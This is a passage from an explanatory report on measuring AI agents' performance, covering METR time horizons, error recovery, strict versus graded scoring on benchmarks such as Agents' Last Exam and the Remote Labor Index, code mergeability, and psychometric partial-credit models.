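The chain formula underestimates the horizon of agents that can repair their errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and notices and fixes 90% of its errors. Then only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. A benchmark of single steps would not measure the agent's ability to recover.

Kwa and colleagues found signs that newer models were better at recovering from mistakes. Of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Such repetition caused 2 of 32 failures by o1, though half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early.

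If an agent recovers from errors at a steady rate, its half-life is longer, but its success rate still falls exponentially with task length. For success to fall more slowly than that, the agent must become less likely to fail as a task goes on, for instance because it gets clearer feedback as the work takes shape. Ord suggested that better recovery might explain why human success falls so slowly. People's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

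A mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve too, even if agents never recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 45 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply 2.5% success on four-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall with time only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks.

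METR's tasks of similar length differ in how often an agent succeeds on them. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been equally likely to succeed or fail, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all of an agent's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if length alone determined the chance of success. A two-hour horizon is therefore a better guide to which tasks an agent can do than to how often it will succeed on a given one.

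In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish a mixture of tasks from a failure rate that falls within each task. This weakens the inference from Hamilton's k to declining failure rates, even if the fit is perfect. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a declining rate. The estimates suggested a rising rate for many of the strongest models, but in the newer data that result disappeared when Zhao included only tasks with measured human times.

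Even that method assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same content. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of small calculations, each of which needed the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. Later experiments traced most of this drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiments covered only two small models and one artificial task, but they show that the first part of a long task can be harder than the same steps given as a short task.

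### Binary and continuous horizons

In July 2026 METR compared ways of measuring an agent against people, including two kinds of time horizon. The binary kind, METR's usual measure, records only whether the agent reached a reference score on each task. The continuous kind uses the time a person would have needed to reach the agent's actual score. In the invented example above, the agent's six runs correspond to between 2.8 and 12.1 hours of human work, with a geometric mean of 6.2 hours. A score of 0.58 corresponds to 7 hours and a score of 0.62 to 9.2 hours. With a threshold of 0.60, the binary method counts 0.58 as a failure, the same as 0.45, and 0.62 as a pass.

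In the earlier experiment that put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at nearly two hours, researchers looked for the task length at which the average score reached 0.5. But a score of 0.5 represents different amounts of work on different tasks. Converting each score into human time first avoids that problem.

METR calls the continuous horizon "much more statistically efficient", meaning that it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs. Pass-or-fail scoring is less precise because it discards how far each score was from the threshold. Suppose an agent's scores follow a bell curve of known width. If the threshold is at the average score, estimating that average from passes and fails takes about 1.6 times as many runs as estimating it equally precisely from the scores themselves. It takes more than eight times as many if the threshold is so high that only 2% of runs pass. Continuous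 scoring therefore helps most on tasks that are far too hard or too easy for the agent.

METR describes two situations in which binary scoring is still reasonable. The first is when it is difficult to measure how human scores rise over many hours of work, since a single reference point is easier to get. The second is when human progress comes in one jump, as when a bug is either fixed or not, so there are no intermediate scores to compare. A continuous horizon has another problem once an agent beats the best recorded human score, because no human time corresponds to its result.

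### What a tenfold rise means

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used methods from item response theory, which jointly estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of those attempting them. Difficulty rises by close to the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task in the suite is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

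An AI's time horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches the AI's ability. Where difficulty barely rises with length, a small gain in ability makes the horizon much longer. Difficulty rises little between 3 and 30 minutes, so moving the horizon across that range took a much smaller gain in ability than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. A forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal gain in ability would overestimate how much models improved between 3 and 30 minutes.

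The new curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a curve of METR's type on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction mainly changes the estimates for earlier ones. The study does not challenge the exponential growth in METR's estimates. Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where the horizons it gives in minutes are misleading.

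For recent models, the shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of those 31 had measured human times. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the estimate. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one error in the curve-fitting had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Since May, METR has described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Continuous scoring would give more information from each run on the long tasks, but it can't show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with length beyond the longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours.

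## Measured progress when both scores are reported

A time horizon uses one scoring rule at a time, so it can't show how much of a trend comes from the rule. Some benchmarks publish a strict and a graded score for the same runs, which allows a direct comparison. *Agents' Last Exam* is the most useful of these because dozens of agents have attempted the same 152 public tasks. On Sun and colleagues' archived leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 38.2% and a mean score of 63.2%, and GPT-6 Astra has 34.2% and 59.3%.

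The two figures overlap, since every fully passed task also adds to the mean. If P is the pass rate and f is the average score on the tasks an agent did not fully pass, then

mean score = P + (1 − P) × f

Opus 5.5 scored 63.2 points, with 38.2 from tasks it finished and 25.0 from tasks it didn't. Its average credit on unfinished tasks, f, was 40.5%, and would be higher without the benchmark's gates.

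### Points, ratios and odds

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in most of the comparisons Sun and colleagues published in mid-2026. On the archived leaderboard, with OpenAI's Codex as the agent software, it has a pass rate of 26.6% and a mean score of 47.9%. The table shows the change from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5 on four scales, for all tasks and for the 38 hardest.

| | Pass rate, all tasks | Mean score, all tasks | Pass rate, hardest 38 | Mean score, hardest 38 |
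|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 47.9% | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 15.8% | 33.9% |
| Gain in points | 11.6 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| New score divided by old | 1.44 | 1.32 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| New odds divided by old | 1.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Cut in the distance to 100% | 16% | 29% | 14% | 23% |

Across all tasks, the mean score improved faster in points, but the pass rate improved faster as a ratio. In odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%), the mean score improved faster across all tasks, but the pass rate improved faster on the hardest ones. These results can therefore support either the claim that agents are improving faster at partial work than at complete work or the opposite claim, depending on the measure and tasks chosen.

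The scales disagree because the two scores start at different levels. A ratio makes progress look larger on the score that starts lower, since going from one passed task to two counts as doubling. The distance to 100% has the opposite effect, because the same gain in points is a larger share of what remains when a score starts higher. Odds are a compromise between the two, but they have a clear meaning only for the pass rate, where they are the number of passes per failure. For the mean score, they are points earned per point missed, which doesn't correspond to the probability of any event.

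Part of the gain from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5 may come from the agent software, because GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Opus ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra also ran in Codex and shows the same pattern. Its pass rate is 7.6 points higher than GPT-5.5's (1.29 times as high), and its mean score is 11.4 points higher (1.24 times as high).

The starting figure is also uncertain. GPT-5.5 in Codex passes 24.0% of the tasks in the paper but 26.6% on the leaderboard, and its mean score on the easiest tier is 64.7% in the paper but 72.4% on the leaderboard. Repeated runs of this configuration varied by only about two points on that tier, so the agent software, the graders or something else probably changed between the two sets of results. With the paper's figure as the baseline, the pass rate rises by 14.2 points instead of 11.6.

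### Four Claude models in the same software

A longer trend is available for Anthropic's Opus models, since the archived leaderboard has four of them in Claude Code:

| Model | Pass rate | Mean score | Average score on unfinished tasks (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.8% | 35.8% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.0% | 45.1% | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.2% | 55.9% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 40.5% |

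More than half of the total gain in pass rate comes in the first step, when the rate nearly doubles. The mean score rises more steadily, by 9, 11 and 7 points. The last column helps explain the difference. From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, nearly all the improvement is in finished tasks, and the average score on unfinished ones barely changes. This could happen if the newer model finished tasks that the older one had nearly completed. Removing those tasks from the unfinished group would lower its average, which would hide any improvement on the rest.

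The jump at the first step, which appears only in the strict score, depends on which run of Opus 4.8 is used. The paper reports another run of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with a pass rate of 15.8%. With that run, the pass rate rises by 2 points, then 16, then 6, so the jump comes one model later, at Opus 5. The mean score jumps there too, since the run's mean was about 36%, judging by its averages on the three tiers. The run cost less than half as much as the one on the leaderboard, so the agent probably did less work per task. The amount of computing an agent uses can therefore affect the shape of the trend more than the choice between strict and graded scoring.

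### The hardest tier

One version of the paper's abstract gives an average pass rate of 2.6% on the 38 hardest tasks, but the paper's main table implies an average of 0.7%. The table lists 15 combinations of a mainstream agent program and a model. Four of them passed one task each and the other eleven passed none, for a total of 4 passes in 570 attempts. The abstract's figure matches the best result, one task in 38, rather than the average.

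Both figures are out of date for agents in late 2026. On the archived leaderboard, Opus 5.5 passes six of the 38 tasks. Claude Fable 5 passes three, with a mean score of 16.5% on this tier. In the paper, it passed none and its mean score was 5.2%. As with Opus 4.8, the leaderboard result came from a more expensive run of the same model.

The floor effect still makes the strict score a poor way to rank agents on this tier. Claude Opus 5 passes five of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes four, but Astra has the higher mean score, 27.4% to 19.7%. One more pass would have tied Astra with Opus 5 on the strict score. The gap of nearly eight points in mean score is harder to attribute to a single task, because one task can change the mean by at most 2.6 points.

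### A new set of tasks

The current version of the benchmark has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, published a leaderboard for it in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one task in pass rate, 43.4% to 42.6%, but Astra leads in mean score, 73.1% to 71.6%. On the older tasks, Opus led by about four points on both scores.

Such reversals are mostly small. The rank correlation between the two scores across the 15 entries is about 0.97, much higher than the 0.50 that Vasileva found for models given up to twelve constraints. The largest difference in rank is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is eleventh in pass rate and fourteenth in mean score.

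Changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the score. Opus 5.5's pass rate is 5.2 points higher and its mean score 8.4 points higher on the new tasks than on the old ones. A later listing has GPT-6.2 Astra in first place on the new version with a pass rate of 47.5%. This is 9.3 points higher than the old version's top pass rate of 38.2%, but more than half of that gain could come from the change of tasks.

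### Freelance projects

The strict score has changed most on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural plans, animations and games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators judged each output by majority vote.

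The scoring uses no rubric. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project and found that an output could satisfy every listed element and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. A client can reject work for a fault that the rubric's author didn't think to list, while a strict score based on the rubric would miss it. Some outputs failed far more basic requirements, such as videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

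In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. To compare agents that almost always failed, the researchers also showed evaluators pairs of AI outputs and asked which was closer to being acceptable. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They fixed the human freelancers' rating at 1,000.

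| Agent | Accepted | Projects out of 240 | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 |

The first-ranked agent had only four more accepted projects than the last, so the ranking by acceptance could easily be due to chance. The Elo ratings use comparisons on all the projects, including those that no agent completed. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means that evaluators should prefer its work about 64% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, so progress was visible in the ratings before it was visible in acceptance.

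The ratings were less useful for estimating acceptance rates. Manus was rated 491 points below the human freelancers, which on the Elo scale implies a win rate of about 5.6%, more than twice its actual acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's implied win rate was 3.3%, about four times its actual acceptance rate. A single set of ratings also could not show how soon acceptance would rise.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. The score had risen 38.8 points in 13 months, and the odds of acceptance had increased about 27-fold. Progress on this benchmark looks fast on every scale because the score started near zero and rose a long way.

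Two strict scores can still show different leads for one model over another. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. On the newer *Agents' Last Exam* tasks, Fable 5.2 has a pass rate of 46.9%, only 3.5 points above Opus 5.5's. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in who judges the work, and either could explain why the leads differ.

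### Code that passes tests and code fit to merge

In software, the usual strict score requires a program to pass every automated test, but a project may need more than that. METR examined this in its August 2025 *Research Update*, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points.

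METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and looked for five kinds of problem: faults in the core function, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in code quality. They counted a change as ready to merge into the project only if it had none of these problems. No change qualified. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of mergeable changes of up to about 18%.

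The review amounts to a rubric with five criteria, so we can also calculate mean credit. All 15 changes had at least three of the five problems, 60% had at least four and 20% had all five. On average, a change had 3.8 problems and so met 1.2 of the five criteria, or 24%. The same agent scores 38% on the tests, and on the review it scores 24% in mean credit and 0% under strict scoring.

All four of the reviewed changes that passed the tests included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Four cases can't establish much, but they suggest that these problems were not much rarer when the core function worked than when it failed.

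METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each change ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes for all changes and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average, so even the changes that passed left about a third of the work to do. Repair time is a graded score with a natural unit, and here it gives the agent considerable credit where the strict score gives none. METR describes its estimates as rough, and the original developers did not make them.

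These results apply to an old model in simple agent software, and to projects with unusually high standards. Human work doesn't always meet such standards either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 changes written by people that had already been merged. They accepted 68% of the human changes. METR therefore reports AI results as a share of that baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Without this adjustment, readers would compare AI with a perfect score and overestimate how far it falls short of people.

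Newer coding benchmarks also score whether a change is fit to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria include correctness, the quality of the tests, style and whether the change stays within its intended scope. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders combine hidden tests with a rubric written by the maintainers.

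The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, but 29.3% on FrontierCode. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%, so Fable's score was 1.2 times Opus's on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.2 times on FrontierCode. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so stricter grading can't fully explain either the lower scores on FrontierCode or the larger ratio.

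Cognition replaced the benchmark with FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The 20-point gap between this score and the 29.3% on the previous version doesn't measure progress, because the versions differ. The new score does show that the best model now produces mergeable changes on about half of a demanding set of tasks, where METR had found none among its 15 a little over a year earlier.

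### Requiring success every time

All-or-nothing scoring can also require a model to succeed on every one of several tries, in which case the tries replace the criteria in the product rule. The best recent data come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on questions most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

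The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants. To meet the strict standard on a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they met the strict standard on only 85.8% of the families.

The researchers sampled six answers to each question, rather than running exactly 16 tries, and calculated the chance that four drawn from the six would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four are error-free, so the question scores 33%. If four are correct, only 1 of the 15 sets is error-free, and the score is 7%. A family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one or two wrong answers can sharply reduce it.

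The product rule helps show where the failures cluster. If every try were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would succeed on all 16 tries about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, did so 92.4% of the time. The table compares the prediction from full independence with a second one, which uses each model's actual success rate on four tries at the same question and assumes only that the four questions in a family are independent.

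| Model | One try | Predicted if all 16 tries are independent | Predicted if only the questions are independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

The second prediction is close to the observed result, so nearly all the clustering is within a single question. A model that gets a question wrong tends to get it wrong again, but the error is a weak predictor of whether it will fail a close variant. When a family had any failures, they were usually on only one of its four questions. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple lack of ability, because a model that couldn't do a type of task would tend to fail the whole family.

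Differences between models, measured in points, look much larger under the strict rule. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. The ratio of their failure rates changes less, with Opus failing 4.0 times as often as Astra on a single try and 4.9 times as often under the strict rule.

Progress over time follows the same pattern. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, accuracy on one try rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the strict score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. The strict gain is three times as large in points, but both failure rates fell by about half, to 46% of the old model's rate on one try and 52% under the strict rule.

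The strict score also combines different kinds of failure. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. More tries might help with the second kind but not the first. Refusals also count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of its runs, but this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points because the refusals fell in families that it might otherwise have passed.

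Kelly and colleagues call the result a "reliability floor", but people also make mistakes on these questions. Four people each answered the original question in every family, and they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries 97.5% of the time. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human figure comes from four different people rather than one person trying four times, and the model's figure includes the variants. Nobody measured how often one person gets all 16 answers right, so a score below 100% doesn't show that a model is less consistent than a person.

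## What psychometrics says about partial credit

Exam designers argued about credit for half-right answers long before anyone graded a language model. Their field, psychometrics, is the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, mostly in people. It has methods for testing whether partial credit makes a score more informative, and its researchers have rescored the same exam answers under many different rules.

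### Difficulty, discrimination and reliability

In psychometrics, an item is a single question or task. Its difficulty, in the simplest sense, is the average score as a share of the maximum, so a higher figure means an easier item. Discrimination is how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, so an item that everyone passes or everyone fails has none. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the correlation between the score on the item and the score on the rest of the test.

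Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between test-takers and not chance. At a reliability of 0.75, a quarter of the variation is noise. Nobody can observe the real differences directly, so researchers estimate reliability from how closely the items agree. For a test of k items with similar spreads of scores and an average correlation of r between two items,

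reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example from AI grading in which 180 responses were scored on ten yes-or-no criteria. The average correlation between criteria was 0.098. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.52, matching the paper's figure, and reaching 0.8 would take 37 such criteria. Reliability also depends on who takes the test, so a benchmark's reliability falls if the models on it become more alike, even when the tasks and grading stay the same.

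### From scores to ability

A person who scores 80% on an easy test may be weaker than one who scores 50% on a hard test. Item response theory deals with this by assuming that each test-taker has a latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects the chance of success on every item. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, that chance is

P(success) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

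Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of success is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Replacing θ − b with a(θ − b) lets items differ in discrimination, since a larger a makes the curve steeper. Nguyen and Fithian used models of this kind to re-estimate METR's time horizons.

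These models usually assume that the product rule holds among test-takers of equal ability. The rule fails if we pool strong and weak test-takers, as it did across Vasileva's fifteen models.

### The partial credit model

The Rasch model covers only right and wrong answers. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended it to items with several ordered scores by applying it to each pair of neighbouring scores. Among test-takers who get either x − 1 or x points on an item, the share who get x is

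exp(θ − bₓ) / (1 + exp(θ − bₓ))

For an item worth 0, 1 or 2 points, the probabilities of the three scores are then

P(0) = 1 / G

P(1) = exp(θ − b₁) / G

P(2) = exp(2θ − b₁ − b₂) / G

where G is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table works this out for an item with b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1. The last column shows how many such items we would need under strict scoring to estimate ability as precisely as from one item with partial credit.

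| Ability (θ) | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points (strict score) | Mean credit | Items needed under strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 15% | 6.0 |
| −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 85% | 1.1 |

Partial credit helps most when measuring weak test-takers, because it reduces the floor effect. A test-taker with an ability of −2 gets full marks only about once in 75 attempts. At an ability of 2, strict scoring loses little information, because test-takers mostly either get full marks or just miss them. The same item could therefore need partial credit for this year's models but hardly benefit from it for next year's stronger ones.

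If the model holds, a test-taker's total score contains all the information about ability that the separate item scores contain, so adding up the points is justified. This is no longer true if some items discriminate better than others. Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* lets discrimination vary between items and finds that this fits data from a US national mathematics assessment better. Points on items that discriminate better should then count for more. These weights come from the data, whereas most AI rubrics weight items by what the author considers important.

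In the partial credit model, the estimated difficulty of a step can depend on the steps that follow it, so b₁ and b₂ should not be read as the difficulties of the first and second steps in a solution. *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* (Verhelst and Verstralen, 2008) shows this with a three-step problem. Students add two numbers, divide the result and then either take a square root or solve a hard integral. In both versions, 45% of students stop after the addition. With the square root, 15% stop after the division and 30% finish, so among students with one or two points, a quarter have two. With the integral, almost nobody finishes and 45% stop after the division, so that share rises to half. The division would therefore look easier in the model when the integral follows it, although it is the same division.

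### Samejima's graded response model

Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, had taken a different approach. Instead of comparing neighbouring scores, the graded response model gives the chance of reaching each score or a higher one. In its logistic form,

P(at least x points) = exp(a(θ − bₓ)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − bₓ)))

The chance of exactly one point is the chance of at least one minus the chance of two. With a = 1, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, a test-taker with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of at least one point and a 27% chance of two. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 therefore have probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27%, compared with 21%, 58% and 21% under Masters's model.

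The results differ because b₁ and b₂ mean different things in the two models. In Samejima's model, b₂ is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of full marks, while in Masters's it is the ability at which one point and two points are equally likely. Samejima's boundaries have to rise with the score, but Masters's parameters can come in any order. In Masters's model with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, a test-taker with an ability of 0 gets one point only 16% of the time, and zero or two points 42% of the time each. That pattern would suit tasks that agents tend either to finish or to fail outright.

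Samejima argued for graded scoring because a test has room for only a few problems that require deep thought, so each should provide as much information as possible. In one puzzle, 883 Japanese students aged about 13 to 15 had to work out which digits the letters in a calculation stood for. Of these, 202 solved it, 187 found the first two letters and got stuck, and 494 did not get that far. All-or-nothing scoring would have put the last two groups together. Samejima's model fitted this puzzle fairly well but a similar one badly, perhaps because the second required more varied reasoning. Samejima had assumed that an item requires the same kind of thinking throughout, which is a strong assumption when an agent has to search the web, build a spreadsheet and write a report.

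### When one strength can offset another weakness

If a task draws on several abilities, the scoring rule should depend on how they combine. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another:

P(success) = exp(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b) / (1 + exp(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

In a conjunctive model, every ability is necessary. Whitely (1980), in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests*, used a Rasch model for each component of a task and multiplied the results:

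P(success) = P₁ × P₂, with Pⱼ = exp(θⱼ − bⱼ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bⱼ))

Suppose a report requires data analysis and clear writing, and every difficulty is 0 and every weight is 1. One agent has an ability of 2 in analysis and −2 in writing, and another has an ability of 0 in both. The compensatory model gives both agents a 50% chance of success. The conjunctive model gives the uneven agent 88% × 12%, or about 10%, and the balanced agent 25%.

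Mean credit is compensatory, because a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on another. With one criterion for analysis and one for writing, both agents would average 50%, while the strict score, which is conjunctive, would give them 10% and 25%. Jannarone (1986) makes the same connection for yes-or-no items in *Conjunctive Item Response Theory Kernels*. The product of the item scores indicates overall ability if every component is necessary, and a weighted sum does if components can compensate for each other.

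Even when every part of a task is necessary, researchers may have reason to record more than the strict score. The uneven agent's 10%, for example, doesn't show that writing is the problem. Whitely had people solve verbal analogies and later tested them separately on stating the rule behind an analogy and on choosing the right answer once they had the rule. *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* (Embretson and Yang, 2006; Embretson is Whitely's later name) describes a similar analysis of synonym questions, in which thinking of a possible synonym mattered far more to success than judging whether it was right.

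With data on both the components and the whole task, researchers can also estimate how often people pass every component but still fail the task. Similarly, an AI's output can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be unacceptable, which is why Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics for freelance projects.

Before 1986, researchers had tried adding products of item scores to ordinary sums, but this did not improve predictions on new data. Jannarone thought this was because they had used linear models for yes-or-no answers.

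### The same exam answers under different rules

Medical schools provide some of the best evidence, because they often use multiple true-false items. Each item has several statements, and the student must mark every one as true or false. One group of researchers used three methods to score the answers to 998 four-statement items from 37 medical exams held in 2015. They also analysed 2,163 ordinary multiple-choice items from the same exams.

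| Scoring rule | Average item score | Reliability | Discrimination | Items needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point if all four statements are right, otherwise none | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 103 |
| One point for four right, half a point for three | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 75 |
| A quarter of a point for each right | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 74 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 87 |

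Strict scoring needed almost 40% more items than either form of partial credit to reach the same reliability. Applying the formula for reliability to the average figures of 0.70 and 0.75 gives only about 29%, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The half-point rule was as reliable as the finer one, so nearly all the benefit came from distinguishing a near miss from a clear failure. The researchers recommended the half-point rule because it also produced a wider range of easy and hard items. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* describes the rule's use in 32 exams that decided whether students at three Swiss medical schools could continue.

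Other studies found less benefit. Tsai and Suen (1993), in *A brief report on a comparison of six scoring methods*, found no statistically significant differences in reliability or discrimination between six ways of scoring multiple true-false items. May, Koskey and colleagues (2023), in *Examining How Using Dichotomous and Partial Credit Scoring Models*, scored a sixth-grade mathematics test with and without partial credit. The results were similar, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. A single study could fail to detect a gain from 0.70 to 0.75, so these findings don't contradict those from the 37 exams. They do suggest that partial credit won't make every test much more reliable.

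Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, controlled how much 507 students knew about obscure subjects, such as Kentucky rifles, by giving each student a fact sheet that let them rule out one, two, three or four of the five options. One group picked an answer, another ranked the options, and a third gave each option a probability. Ranks and probabilities both produced more reliable scores than right-or-wrong answers. The groups differed in how they answered as well as in how they were scored, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. It does show that a wrong answer can conceal partial knowledge, because a student who had ruled out three options and one who had ruled out only one could both be marked wrong.

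### Guessing and the pass mark

Scoring rules affect the average score much more than they affect reliability. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) applied 41 scoring methods to dental students' past answers. On 18 multiple true-false items, the average score was 0.51 under strict scoring and 0.86 with equal credit for each statement. Across all the methods, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.96. The average was therefore below the dental school's 60% pass mark under strict scoring and above it with credit for each statement.

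Guessing accounts for part of the difference. On average, a student who guesses on four true-false statements gets two right, but gets all four right only once in 16 attempts. The next table shows the average score from pure guessing, and how many statements a student must know to average 60% while guessing on the rest.

| Scoring rule for four statements | Score from pure guessing | Knowledge needed to average 60% |
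|---|---|---|
| All four right or nothing | 6% | 76% |
| Half a point for three right | 19% | 58% |
| A quarter of a point for each right | 50% | 20% |

Depending on the scoring rule, a pass mark of 60% can therefore require a student to know three quarters of the material or only a fifth of it. Kanzow and colleagues note that with ordinary five-option questions, the student must know half. Tsai and Suen likewise concluded that the choice of rule matters when an exam has a fixed pass mark, even if it doesn't affect reliability.

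Guessing also adds noise. Doğan and Karakaya (2025) point out in *The comparison of methods in multiple response item type scoring* that lucky answers weaken the relationship between items and so lower reliability. Hints also raise average scores. In the dental exams, true-false items with clues in their wording, such as an absolute "never" or a correct statement longer than the rest, averaged 0.91 when scored with credit for each statement, compared with 0.84 for items without clues.

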